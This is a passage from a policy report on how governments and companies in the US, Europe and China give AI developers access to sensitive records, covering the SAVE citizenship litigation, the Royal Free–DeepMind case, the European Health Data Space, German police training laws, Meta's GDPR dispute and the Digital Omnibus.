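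The government has had more success with SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In May 2025 the department connected it to the SSA's records and let states check many voters at once. A state uploads a voter's name and date of birth or Social Security number, the SSA searches its files, and SAVE returns either confirmation that the voter is a citizen or a request for more information.

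Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded system in June 2026. She reasoned that checking voters was not a compatible use of data the SSA had collected to administer benefits and work authorisation. The SSA had warned that its citizenship information might be out of date for other purposes, and Sooknanan found that states had cancelled the registrations of citizens whom SAVE had wrongly identified as non-citizens.

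The Supreme Court suspended her ruling on 25 September 2026, so SAVE can operate while the appeal continues. Under a 1996 immigration law, no other law may stop agencies from sending citizenship and immigration information to Homeland Security. The majority thought this law probably overrides the Privacy Act in this case. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials but does not repeal Congress's own limits on disclosure. The majority called that distinction "illusory" (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026).

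The majority's reasoning would not clearly justify the IRS agreement, because an address is not information about citizenship. It would help an AI developer even less, because the 1996 law covers information going to and from Homeland Security. SAVE looks people up in existing files, and neither ruling describes a developer training AI on those files.

### The case for consolidation

Supporters of consolidation point to fraud, which the GAO estimated in 2024 costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Musk argued that the biggest weakness was that "these databases don't talk to each other" (Rogelberg, *Judge*, Fortune, 2026). An agency without access to death records may keep paying people who have died. The Treasury prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments in the first five months after Congress gave it temporary access to the SSA's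 full death file. The administration also argues, on security grounds, that immigration officers and election officials need reliable information about who is in the country and who may vote.

The death file also shows that some of these gains require little data sharing. Congress authorised one dataset for one purpose, and the Treasury did not need to open its systems to a visiting team. Cote made a similar point about OPM, where earlier modernisation projects were done without access to personal records and the government could not explain why DOGE's needed it.

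Critics worry about security as well as privacy, because pooled databases are more attractive to hackers and engineers may carry copies away on their own devices. Borges's complaint concerned one such risk, a live copy of Numident outside the usual safeguards. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that the silos order serves deportation at the expense of privacy and goes against good data security practice. Separate files also keep an error in one from automatically depriving someone of a benefit or a vote elsewhere, an advantage that proponents of the fraud argument tend to overlook.

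It is unclear whether consolidating federal records would improve American AI. The government could use a pooled database to train a better fraud detector, and the Treasury already uses machine learning to find cheque fraud. A commercial developer would benefit only if it could take the data, or the trained model, out of the agency.

### Federal data released for AI

American law can let developers use sensitive federal records once an agency has removed the identities. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, gave DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the de-identified health records of 703,782 patients. In 2019 the two described a model trained on these records to predict acute kidney injury. The model predicted 56 percent of cases in hospital, and 90 percent of those severe enough to need later dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alarms for every correct one. Despite its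 size, the dataset was a poor sample of the public. Only about 6 percent of the patients were women, and a later study found that the model worked less well for them.

Faces are harder to de-identify. NIST has published about 1,300 police photographs of some 500 people for developers to use. All of these people had died, so the Privacy Act, which protects only the living, did not cover them. NIST does not release the photographs it uses in its main tests.

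Scientific data raise fewer of these problems. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, began in 1971 at Brookhaven, a federal laboratory, and US agencies still help fund it. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on roughly 170,000 of its structures. Few government datasets have had such a clear effect on an AI system. Developers in any country, including China, can download the archive.

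The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the world's largest and best collection of scientific data prepared for AI, with quality standards for fields such as biology and materials science. It proposes secure computing environments where approved users could work with restricted federal data. It also calls for privacy and confidentiality protections.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train scientific models on federal data. His order requires the department to build a platform combining its supercomputers with government, open and proprietary datasets. The department must also plan how to digitise and standardise the data, track their origin, and add material from universities, companies and other agencies. Outside partners must follow common rules on data access and cybersecurity. In December the department announced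 agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, but did not specify which datasets each would receive.

The programme is the closest American counterpart to China's effort to supply data through a national agency, but its data come mainly from experiments and simulations. Better data on fusion or new alloys could greatly improve scientific models, though they will not help a company recognise faces. The government can share such data without first weakening the Privacy Act.

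### The rule on bulk data transfers

While agencies were opening records to one another, the Justice Department was closing a route to China. Its rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025 and covers six "countries of concern", including Russia and Iran. It bars American companies from selling them, or firms and people tied to them, data above certain amounts:

| Type of data | More than |
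|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with device numbers | 100,000 people |

The limits apply even to anonymised or encrypted data. Employment, investment and supplier contracts that would give such parties access are generally legal only with prescribed security measures. The rule applies to any amount of certain data about government personnel and sensitive sites.

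The 2024 executive order behind the rule warned, among other things, that hostile countries could use bulk data to develop and refine their AI. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese company than for an American one to buy American medical scans or location histories. But it exempts information that is already lawfully public, so it does not stop a Chinese developer from downloading English web pages to train a language model.

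## European hospital and police records given to AI developers

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients four years before DeepMind described its kidney model trained on American veterans' records. This is the best-known European case of a public body giving an AI company sensitive records in bulk. There is no public evidence that DeepMind trained a model on the Royal Free records.

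### The Royal Free agreement

The Royal Free signed an information-sharing agreement with Google, DeepMind's owner, on 29 September 2015. In October it sent DeepMind five years of records, and a live feed then added new ones. Each admission, discharge, test order or test result generated a message, and some messages included notes typed by hospital staff. According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024), nobody asked the patients for consent. The trust also did not use the statutory procedure for sharing confidential medical records without consent.

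DeepMind wanted the records for Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a fixed formula, already standard in English hospitals, that compares the creatinine level in a patient's blood with earlier results. It did not learn from patients' data. The trust's reason for transferring so many records was that the app needed old blood test results for anyone who might come into hospital.

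DeepMind designed and built the app with synthetic (made-up) data and used real records to test its safety. Google gave evidence that the tests involved 200 to 300 patients. The patients' lawyer cited a letter from the regulator to argue that they involved all 1.6 million. The High Court accepted Google's figure, and the Court of Appeal did not need to settle the dispute. In either case, the tests would not have trained a model, because testing a fixed formula changes no parameters.

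However, the companies could have used the records for training. In October 2015 they asked a research ethics committee to approve a project that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and other deterioration, and the committee agreed the next month. Google and DeepMind later gave evidence that they had not pursued the wider project that included this work. Their agreement with the trust also allowed them to use the records for purposes beyond direct patient care, including developing capabilities that might bring in business later.

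### The regulator's finding and the lawsuit

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the British law in force before the GDPR. The trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test, according to the Commissioner's statement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) adds that the trust's shortcomings breached at least four requirements of the Act. The ruling was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, not against DeepMind.

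The Commissioner imposed no fine. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that the trust had to sign an undertaking to change its practices, and that Streams could keep using the data. A law firm hired by the trust concluded in 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing the app could count as part of direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, disagreed. The hospitals stopped using Streams for kidney injury in about November 2019 and had abandoned it completely by the end of January 2023.

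Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records they had received. English law allows such a claim only if all the people represented have the same interest in it. Prismall therefore had to show that even the person with the weakest case could win, such as someone whose record mentioned one trivial visit that they had already made public. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

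The judges did not decide whether the transfer was lawful, and individual patients might have had good claims if they had sued in time. But few people would pay for a lawsuit over one hospital record. The court acknowledged that a representative claim for misuse of private information will always be "very difficult to bring", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Court of Appeal upholds strike out of representative action* (2025). Nine years after the transfer, the patients had received no compensation, despite an official finding in their favour.

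### Applying to the European Health Data Space

The Royal Free and Google negotiated their own terms in private. Under the European Health Data Space, a developer will instead apply to a public authority, and the law will set most of the conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) created the system and came into force in March 2025, but developers cannot use the system yet. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation*, most of the rules on secondary use, meaning any use other than treating the patient, will apply from March 2029, and will extend to genomic data and several other categories in 2031. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to settle technical matters such as the design of the network that will link national systems.

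*The European Health Data Space* (De Barros, 2024) describes how developers will get access to health data. A developer will first consult a public catalogue of the data that hospitals, registries and other holders have, then apply to a health data access body, an authority that each member state must designate. If the body grants a permit, it will collect the data from the holders, prepare them and make them available in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where the developer can work on the data but not take them away.

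*Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments* explains that an applicant has to show a justified purpose and adequate safeguards. The applicant normally receives anonymised data. If that would not be enough, it can ask for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names so that one patient's records stay linked. According to KEI (2026), a guide from the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, the applicant must clearly justify needing pseudonymised data. A company that needs only statistics can file a simpler request.

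The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, according to the unofficial guide *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*. The work must relate to health or care, but the result may be a commercial product. For instance, a company could train a tumour detector on hospital scans and sell it, but a request for doctors' notes to improve a general chatbot would probably fail. The regulation bans using the data to discriminate in insurance, advertise or develop harmful products. It also bans attempts to re-identify patients.

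Users may not download or copy pseudonymised data, according to the Spanish government's portal datos.gob.es. It is harder to judge whether developers may take out their trained models, which they want most. The regulation lets users remove only non-personal data, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The developer will presumably have to satisfy the access body that nobody could recover a patient's record from the model's parameters. If access bodies demand near-certainty, companies could spend months training models they are not allowed to keep.

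Patients' data is available for secondary use unless they opt out, which they can do at any time without giving a reason. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already granted. Member states may also let some users, chiefly public bodies with an important public task, access the data of people who opted out. An opt-out system removes the need to ask millions of people for consent, which would be impractical for old hospital records. However, a model could be skewed if one group of patients opts out much more often than others.

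The European Union regulation also limits access for applicants established outside the EU, who are eligible only if their country joins the network or gives European applicants access on terms no more restrictive than the EU's. A developer in China would first need the Chinese government to open Chinese health data to Europeans on comparable terms. Access bodies must generally store and process personal health data inside the EU or in a country whose data protection the Commission has recognised as adequate.

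### Police data under the Law Enforcement Directive

Police records fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, not the Health Data Space. The directive lets a police force reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. Reuse outside law enforcement needs specific legal authorisation. People can complain to an independent authority, go to court and claim compensation.

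The directive has no provision on training AI. A police force that wants to use its own files to improve a crime-prediction or image-search model must therefore rely on a general power or ask its legislature for a new one. German states have begun to pass laws granting such powers. The most informative text is a bill that the government of Baden-Württemberg introduced in September 2025.

### German laws on training with police data

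Section 57a of the Baden-Württemberg Landtag's bill *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) lets the police use personal data they already hold to develop, train, test, validate and monitor IT products. They may do so only as far as necessary, in particular because the product needs unaltered data or because removing identities from the data would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. They must prevent discriminatory algorithms and keep the method traceable as far as technology allows. They may not use data from surveillance inside homes.

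The police may also give the data to private bodies. The recipient must prove that the staff working with the data are public officials or have formally accepted a legal duty of secrecy, and the data must be technically protected against unauthorised access. The section does not limit private recipients to European companies or non-profit institutes. It also does not specify who owns the trained model or whether a company may sell it to other customers, so the contract and general data protection law would have to settle those questions.

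The same bill is much stricter about searching police files than about training on them. A force may run an automated analysis across its databases only if there is a danger to life or another important interest, or if facts point to a serious crime. It must also leave out the case records of uninvolved people. Section 57a, which covers training, requires neither a danger nor a suspected crime, and it does not exclude the records of witnesses or victims. The difference makes some sense, because a search can lead police to investigate someone and training normally does not. But a burglary victim's file could be given to a software company for product development even when the police could not run it through their own analysis platform.

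Saxony's parliament passed a broader law on 24 June 2026 by 60 votes to 53, according to *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen* (Pitz, 2026). It allows a data analysis platform, cameras that recognise behaviour and faces, and searches of the internet for a person's face or voice. The text published by the Freistaat Sachsen includes a new section 79c on developing, training and testing rule-based and learning systems. Elsewhere the text forbids "self-learning systems" for matching faces and voices. This term probably means software that keeps changing while the police use it, since a ban on all trained models would rule out nearly every modern facial recognition program.

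Supporters argued that officers have to analyse more and more digital data in less time and can no longer do it by hand. Saxony's interior minister, Armin Schuster, said the law was within the range of other states' laws. Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warned that legalising biometric surveillance now would build infrastructure for a future authoritarian government. Pitz reports that similar concerns about the next election were widespread.

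The federal government has proposed comparable powers. Its bills, presented on 29 April 2026, would let police forces train AI models on personal data, according to a Bundestag document. The civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects that the drafts would allow the transfer of police data to private companies for this purpose (GFF, 2026). It also argues that they contain no requirements to protect highly sensitive police data from leaks, manipulation or misuse.

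### The 2023 ruling and the pending complaints

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set limits on police data analysis on 16 February 2023. Hesse and Hamburg had each passed a law permitting such analysis, and Hesse had bought Palantir's Gotham program. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and Hesse's unconstitutional. It reasoned that linking records can reveal things about people that no single record would, so the analysis interferes with their rights even if the police collected every record lawfully. The more data the police combine and the more powerful their method, the stronger their reason for the analysis must be. The judges saw a particular danger in self-learning systems because officers may be unable to trace how these systems reach a result.

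According to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026), the court told legislators to repair the law, as it had in almost three dozen earlier rulings on the information powers of security agencies. It did not ban the technology. The two states revised their provisions, and a wave of new federal and state legislation followed.

The ruling concerned analysis for police operations, and the judges did not decide when the police may train a model. Their reasoning suggests that training needs its own justification, because it is a new use of the data. It is unclear how strong that justification must be. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers many of the constitutional limits unresolved. She adds that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so their training data must meet quality requirements.

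Two of the new laws are already before the court. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein 2024) challenges Hesse's revised provision, and *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Moini 2025) challenges Bavaria's Article 61a. Both complaints concern data analysis, so a victory would not automatically strike down the training powers in other states. The court may still comment on training. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx 2026), an opinion on the Hesse case, has a separate chapter on training.

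### Comparison with a Chinese police contract

| | European Health Data Space | Baden-Württemberg police bill | Chinese police contract under current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Health and care, including commercial products | IT products, apparently for police work | Public security and the agreed task |
| Access | Secure environment, no copying of patient records | Transfer to companies whose staff accept a duty of secrecy | Work on behalf of the police, no unauthorised keeping or sharing of footage |
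| Commercial reuse | Allowed for health products if the model contains no personal data | No specific rule | Banned for footage, no rule on the trained model |
| Remedy | Access body, data protection authority and courts | Data protection authority and courts | Mainly police supervision and internal discipline |

Europe and China have more similar written limits on purpose and access than the usual contrast between them suggests. On paper, a Chinese contractor has less freedom with police footage today than Google had with the Royal Free's records in 2015. But contracts such as the 2018 one in Heilongjiang predate China's current camera rules, and it is unclear how strictly police departments enforce the rules.

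The Health Data Space could allow the most commercial reuse of the three. Any qualified company can apply for the same hospital data, whereas a Chinese police department supplies data only to its contractor. Like the Chinese rules, Baden-Württemberg's bill regulates the records but leaves the terms for the trained model to the contract.

Europe and China differ most clearly in the remedies people have. A German resident can challenge a police law before judges who have struck down similar laws, and an independent authority can examine how the police use the data. In China, the police both supply the footage and supervise its use. European remedies can be weak, as the Royal Free patients found, but the regulator investigated a public hospital and published its conclusions.

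### Evidence of delay

It is hard to measure whether these conditions hold back European AI, and the Health Data Space has no track record yet. Under its rules, an access body has three months to decide on a complete application, data holders normally have another three to deliver the data, and the body then has two months to make the data available. A developer could therefore wait eight months even if everyone meets their deadlines, and extensions could push the wait past a year. By comparison, the Royal Free sent its records to DeepMind within about a month of signing.

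An eight-month wait may still be an improvement for many developers. European health data are scattered across institutions and often incompatible, so a company that wants records from several countries now has to negotiate with each holder. The catalogue and common permits could help small firms most, since hospitals are less likely to respond to them than to Google.

Baden-Württemberg offers the clearest sign of a legal obstacle. Its government wrote in its bill that it needed a legal basis for developing and training products outside purely scientific research. It also wanted to depend less on foreign products, especially those from outside Europe. The government evidently believed that existing law made it harder for the police to build their own software, but the bill gives no example of a project that failed for this reason.

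DeepMind's work in Britain is evidence that European privacy law did not prevent medical AI. In 2018, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London described a model trained on 14,884 de-identified eye scans. It matched or outperformed specialists in deciding how urgently patients needed treatment. The ethics committee had also approved machine learning on the Royal Free's data, so the law may not be why DeepMind dropped that work. DeepMind's later kidney model used de-identified American records, and British records could also have been de-identified.

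Access to footage does not guarantee quick progress. Police in the German city of Mannheim have worked since 2018 with Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute, on software that recognises punches and kicks in live street video, but it was still under development more than five years later. One likely reason is that fights are rare, so even a camera that runs all day records few examples for a model to learn from.

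## EU data protection law and training on personal data

European hospitals and police forces need specific legal authority to supply sensitive records to AI developers. A private company can more easily train on data it already holds, because it can claim a legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. Regulators and judges examined this claim closely when Meta wanted to train a language model on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. EU governments now want to write this use of legitimate interest into the GDPR.

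### Meta's pause in 2024 and launch in 2025

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main regulator in the EU, that it intended to train AI models on data from adult users in Europe. It announced the plan on 10 June and meant to start on 26 June. Meta postponed the training after the Irish regulator and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, raised concerns. In September the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, so that authorities across Europe would apply the same rules. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December.

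Meta then revised its plan, adding a right to object and measures to remove identifying details from the data. In April 2025 it announced that training would begin on 27 May, about a year later than first planned (Freshfields, 2025). The data included profile pictures, comments, reviews, photos, videos and audio that adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts. Meta also planned to use people's conversations with its AI. The Irish regulator did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

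The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. The full ruling, available from the association, shows how the court applied the legitimate-interest test to AI training.

### The three-part test

Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a company must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

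A commercial interest can be legitimate if it is clear, real and current. Meta wanted to offer an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that could answer questions in chats, plan holidays and help people write. The Cologne judges accepted this interest because Meta had described the product concretely and was about to start work. Few developers are likely to fail this test. The European Data Protection Board and Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, also accept that training a model can be a legitimate interest.

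To prove necessity, Meta had to show that no equally effective method would intrude less on people's privacy. The consumer association suggested training on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on conversations with Meta's AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify each item of data separately. The judges refused to set requirements that no developer could meet, since that would make legitimate interest useless as a legal basis for training. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, they had no doubt that training needed large amounts of data and that nobody could reliably anonymise all of it. But because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its account was more likely true than false.

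The balancing of interests depends mainly on what people could reasonably expect and how the processing might affect them. Anyone could already read the posts and find them through a search engine, so the judges saw little risk that training would cause someone to lose a job or a friendship. They took more seriously the risk that a model might memorise personal details and repeat them to strangers. Meta can remove such details from a trained model only to a limited extent, but it told the court that it would leave them out of future training so that they would gradually disappear from its models.

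The judges found that users could expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Hamburg's data protection commissioner preferred 27 May 2025 as the cutoff. The judges still ruled for Meta on older posts because users had the right to object. Users had about six weeks to do so before training began, and they could also make their posts private.

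The right to object gives little protection to people who appear in someone else's posts. If a woman publishes a photograph of a colleague, only she can object to its use, and the colleague may not have an account. Schools, kindergartens and companies with public pages could not object at all. The judges acknowledged these gaps but expected little harm, partly because a detail that occurs only once in a huge dataset will probably never appear in the model's output. They also gave weight to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. This is the weakest part of the balancing, because a general industrial goal could justify almost any training.

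The PIPL lets people refuse the use of their public information, a right similar to the opt-out Meta offered in Europe, but a Chinese social network would not have to show that its interest outweighs the user's.

### Sensitive data in the posts

The court had more difficulty with the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. Millions of public posts will inevitably reveal illnesses, religious beliefs and political opinions. In an earlier case against Meta, the Court of Justice had ruled that the ban covers a whole dataset if a company collects it in bulk, cannot separate out the sensitive items, and no exception applies to them.

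One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. The Cologne judges applied it to users' public posts about their own health, but not to posts about a neighbour's health. For the neighbour, they relied on a 2019 case which held that a search engine has to remove sensitive results only after the person concerned asks. The judges reasoned that the ban on Meta's training likewise takes effect only when someone requests removal.

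The comparison with search engines is doubtful, because a search engine can drop a link the same day, whereas a company cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model. The judges admitted this difficulty but argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, which lawmakers could not have intended when they passed the AI Act. heise's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges also expected to consider asking the Court of Justice about the point if the dispute reached full proceedings.

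### Later proceedings

Hamburg's commissioner had opened urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months, according to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He dropped the proceedings after the Cologne ruling. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court to stop the training, which had already begun. The court rejected the application on 12 August 2025 because the matter was not urgent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*.

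The Cologne judgment is final in the injunction proceedings, but the parties can still bring a full case. Neither German court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. Meta's training therefore went ahead on the basis of a provisional assessment by one regional court and the Irish regulator's decision not to intervene.

### Anonymous models under Opinion 28/2024

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers would like to treat a finished model as anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board later took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024, deciding that authorities must examine each model individually.

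A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that users could obtain such data through their questions, intentionally or not. A model that gives a private citizen's address when someone asks for it would not count as anonymous. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with records of how it chose and cleaned the training data, and with tests in which specialists try to make the model reveal personal data.

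The Board also considered what happens if a developer trains a model unlawfully. It distinguished three situations:

- The model still contains personal data, and the same company uses it. An authority must judge case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
- The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it. That company should carry out an appropriate check on whether the developer trained the model lawfully, for example by looking for a regulator's or court's finding against it.
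- The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier violation does not taint it. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users enter.

Authorities can fine the developer for the original violation in all three situations. They can also order it to correct or erase data and, if milder measures would not be enough, to delete the model, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done in a few cases. However, the rule on anonymous models creates an incentive to train unlawfully, because a company that then removes all personal data from the model may be able to keep it. Fines are the main deterrent in that case.

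The opinion guides national authorities and is not legislation. A court can interpret the GDPR differently.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A separate part, which postpones deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text with the Commission.

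| | Law today | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Possible under the general rule on legitimate interest | New article on legitimate interest for AI | Similar article, numbered 88bis |
| Right to object | For processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, on grounds specific to the person | Unconditional for AI processing under the new article | Existing right, for AI processing on any legal basis |
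| Sensitive data | Banned unless an exception applies | New exception for leftover sensitive data in AI training | The exception, with more safeguards |
| Definition of personal data | Covers anyone who is identifiable | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

The Council's position on AI changed during the year. In February the EU's data protection authorities supported the new article on legitimate interest on condition that lawmakers added safeguards, but in April the member states rejected it (Agence Europe, 2026). By October the article was back in the draft.

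Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but a court or regulator could reject it. In Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, because the article refers to the existing rule that requires this.

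The privacy group noyb reads Article 88bis very differently. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically presume that a company's interest prevails whenever it processes data "in the context of AI", even if the data comes from old chats or concerns people who had never used the company's products. How much the reform matters in practice depends on which reading the courts adopt. If they still apply the full balancing test, the article mostly confirms what the Cologne court and the Data Protection Board have already accepted. If they take the article as a signal that the developer's interest normally prevails, people will find it much harder to challenge a developer that offers fewer safeguards than Meta did.

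The Council also added a reference to the right to object. As noyb points out, people already have this right when a company relies on legitimate interest. It is also limited, because a person must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* raises the more basic problem that an objection achieves little once a company has trained the model. The right would therefore be much less useful without advance notice, such as the six weeks Meta gave.

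The Council's text would partly replace the Cologne court's improvised solution for sensitive data. The new exception would not allow companies to collect such data deliberately for training, but it would cover data that ended up in a dataset incidentally. A company that found sensitive data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The Council's proposal is stricter in this respect than the Cologne court, which required Meta to act only after a request.

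### Pseudonymised data

Whoever holds the key to pseudonymised data can still link the codes to names. The Commission wanted to redefine personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation just because someone else could identify the person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

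The Council kept the definition of personal data but put part of the idea into a new Article 25a. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them, but would become personal data again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. A contractor working for another organisation would always be subject to the GDPR. The Data Protection Board would explain how to pseudonymise and anonymise data properly. Part of this is already law, because the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for every recipient.

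This article could matter more than Article 88bis for data held by governments. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and gives the records to a developer who cannot reverse the process. The developer could train on the records without a legal basis under the GDPR. The hospital would still need a legal basis to share the records, because it holds the key, and medical confidentiality would still apply. Detailed medical records are also hard to pseudonymise safely, because a rare disease combined with a postcode and a birth year may be enough to identify someone. Neither article requires public bodies to share data.

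### Supporters and opponents

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and not only to defend privacy. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of the effects of the new cookie rules. According to Cornelißen, Germany's main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Germany had even tried to exempt certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

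During the negotiations, Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria objected that an article about AI would break with the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia warned that special rules for a single technology could fragment the law. Spain wanted companies to remain required to justify using real data, and to anonymise it.

The Irish government, which chaired the Council's negotiations, presented the reform as a way to cut compliance costs without lowering standards. Thomas Byrne, its minister for European affairs, said the measures would "boost competitiveness and innovation". The foreign and trade minister, Helen McEntee, said they would maintain high standards for privacy and citizens' rights, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

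Many businesses wanted the reform to go further. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the Commission's proposal as a necessary first step, but complained that it left untouched most of the rules that decide whether AI businesses are viable. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) calls the proposal largely an "administrative clean-up". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's weaker June draft for moving much of the reform into non-binding explanations and guidance from the Data Protection Board. The October text restores the article on AI, which addresses part of that criticism.

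Max Schrems, who founded noyb, calls the Council's plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. His economic objection, which is at least as important as his legal one, is that a rule helping every company use the data it already holds would help Google and Meta most. Large American companies have collected European data for decades and have the money to train on it, while most European companies have neither the data nor the money. The Cologne ruling supports him on this point, since it benefited Meta, an American company.

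The two MEPs leading the European Parliament's work on the package are also divided. Aura Salla, a conservative, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, doubts Europe can become more competitive by weakening fundamental rights. Other members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments to their draft. A June version largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The final law may therefore differ considerably from the Council's text.

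### Delayed products and excluded data

Salla's argument assumes that the GDPR has held back European AI. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before proposing the reform. The €5 billion figure is for the whole package and is not an estimate of how much AI models would improve.

Delays are the easiest drawback to document. Meta began training on European posts 11 months later than planned. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after opening it to most of the world, because the Irish regulator had asked for more information. Meta's AI assistant reached EU users in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch. Meta blamed Europe's complex regulation in general, so it is unclear how much of that delay the GDPR caused. The delays affected when Europeans could use the products more than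 where companies could develop them, and Meta and Google continued to improve their models elsewhere.

The GDPR has also kept some data out of training. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X, formerly Twitter, to court over its use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the European personal data it had collected from those posts between 7 May and 1 August, and later made the commitment permanent. That data was a small part of what the company held worldwide.

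### Investment and the cost of data

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They found that investment in European technology ventures fell relative to investment in American ones, especially for young companies and those that relied on data. The study covers only short-term effects in the years before generative AI, and investors may have been reacting partly to uncertainty about an untested law.

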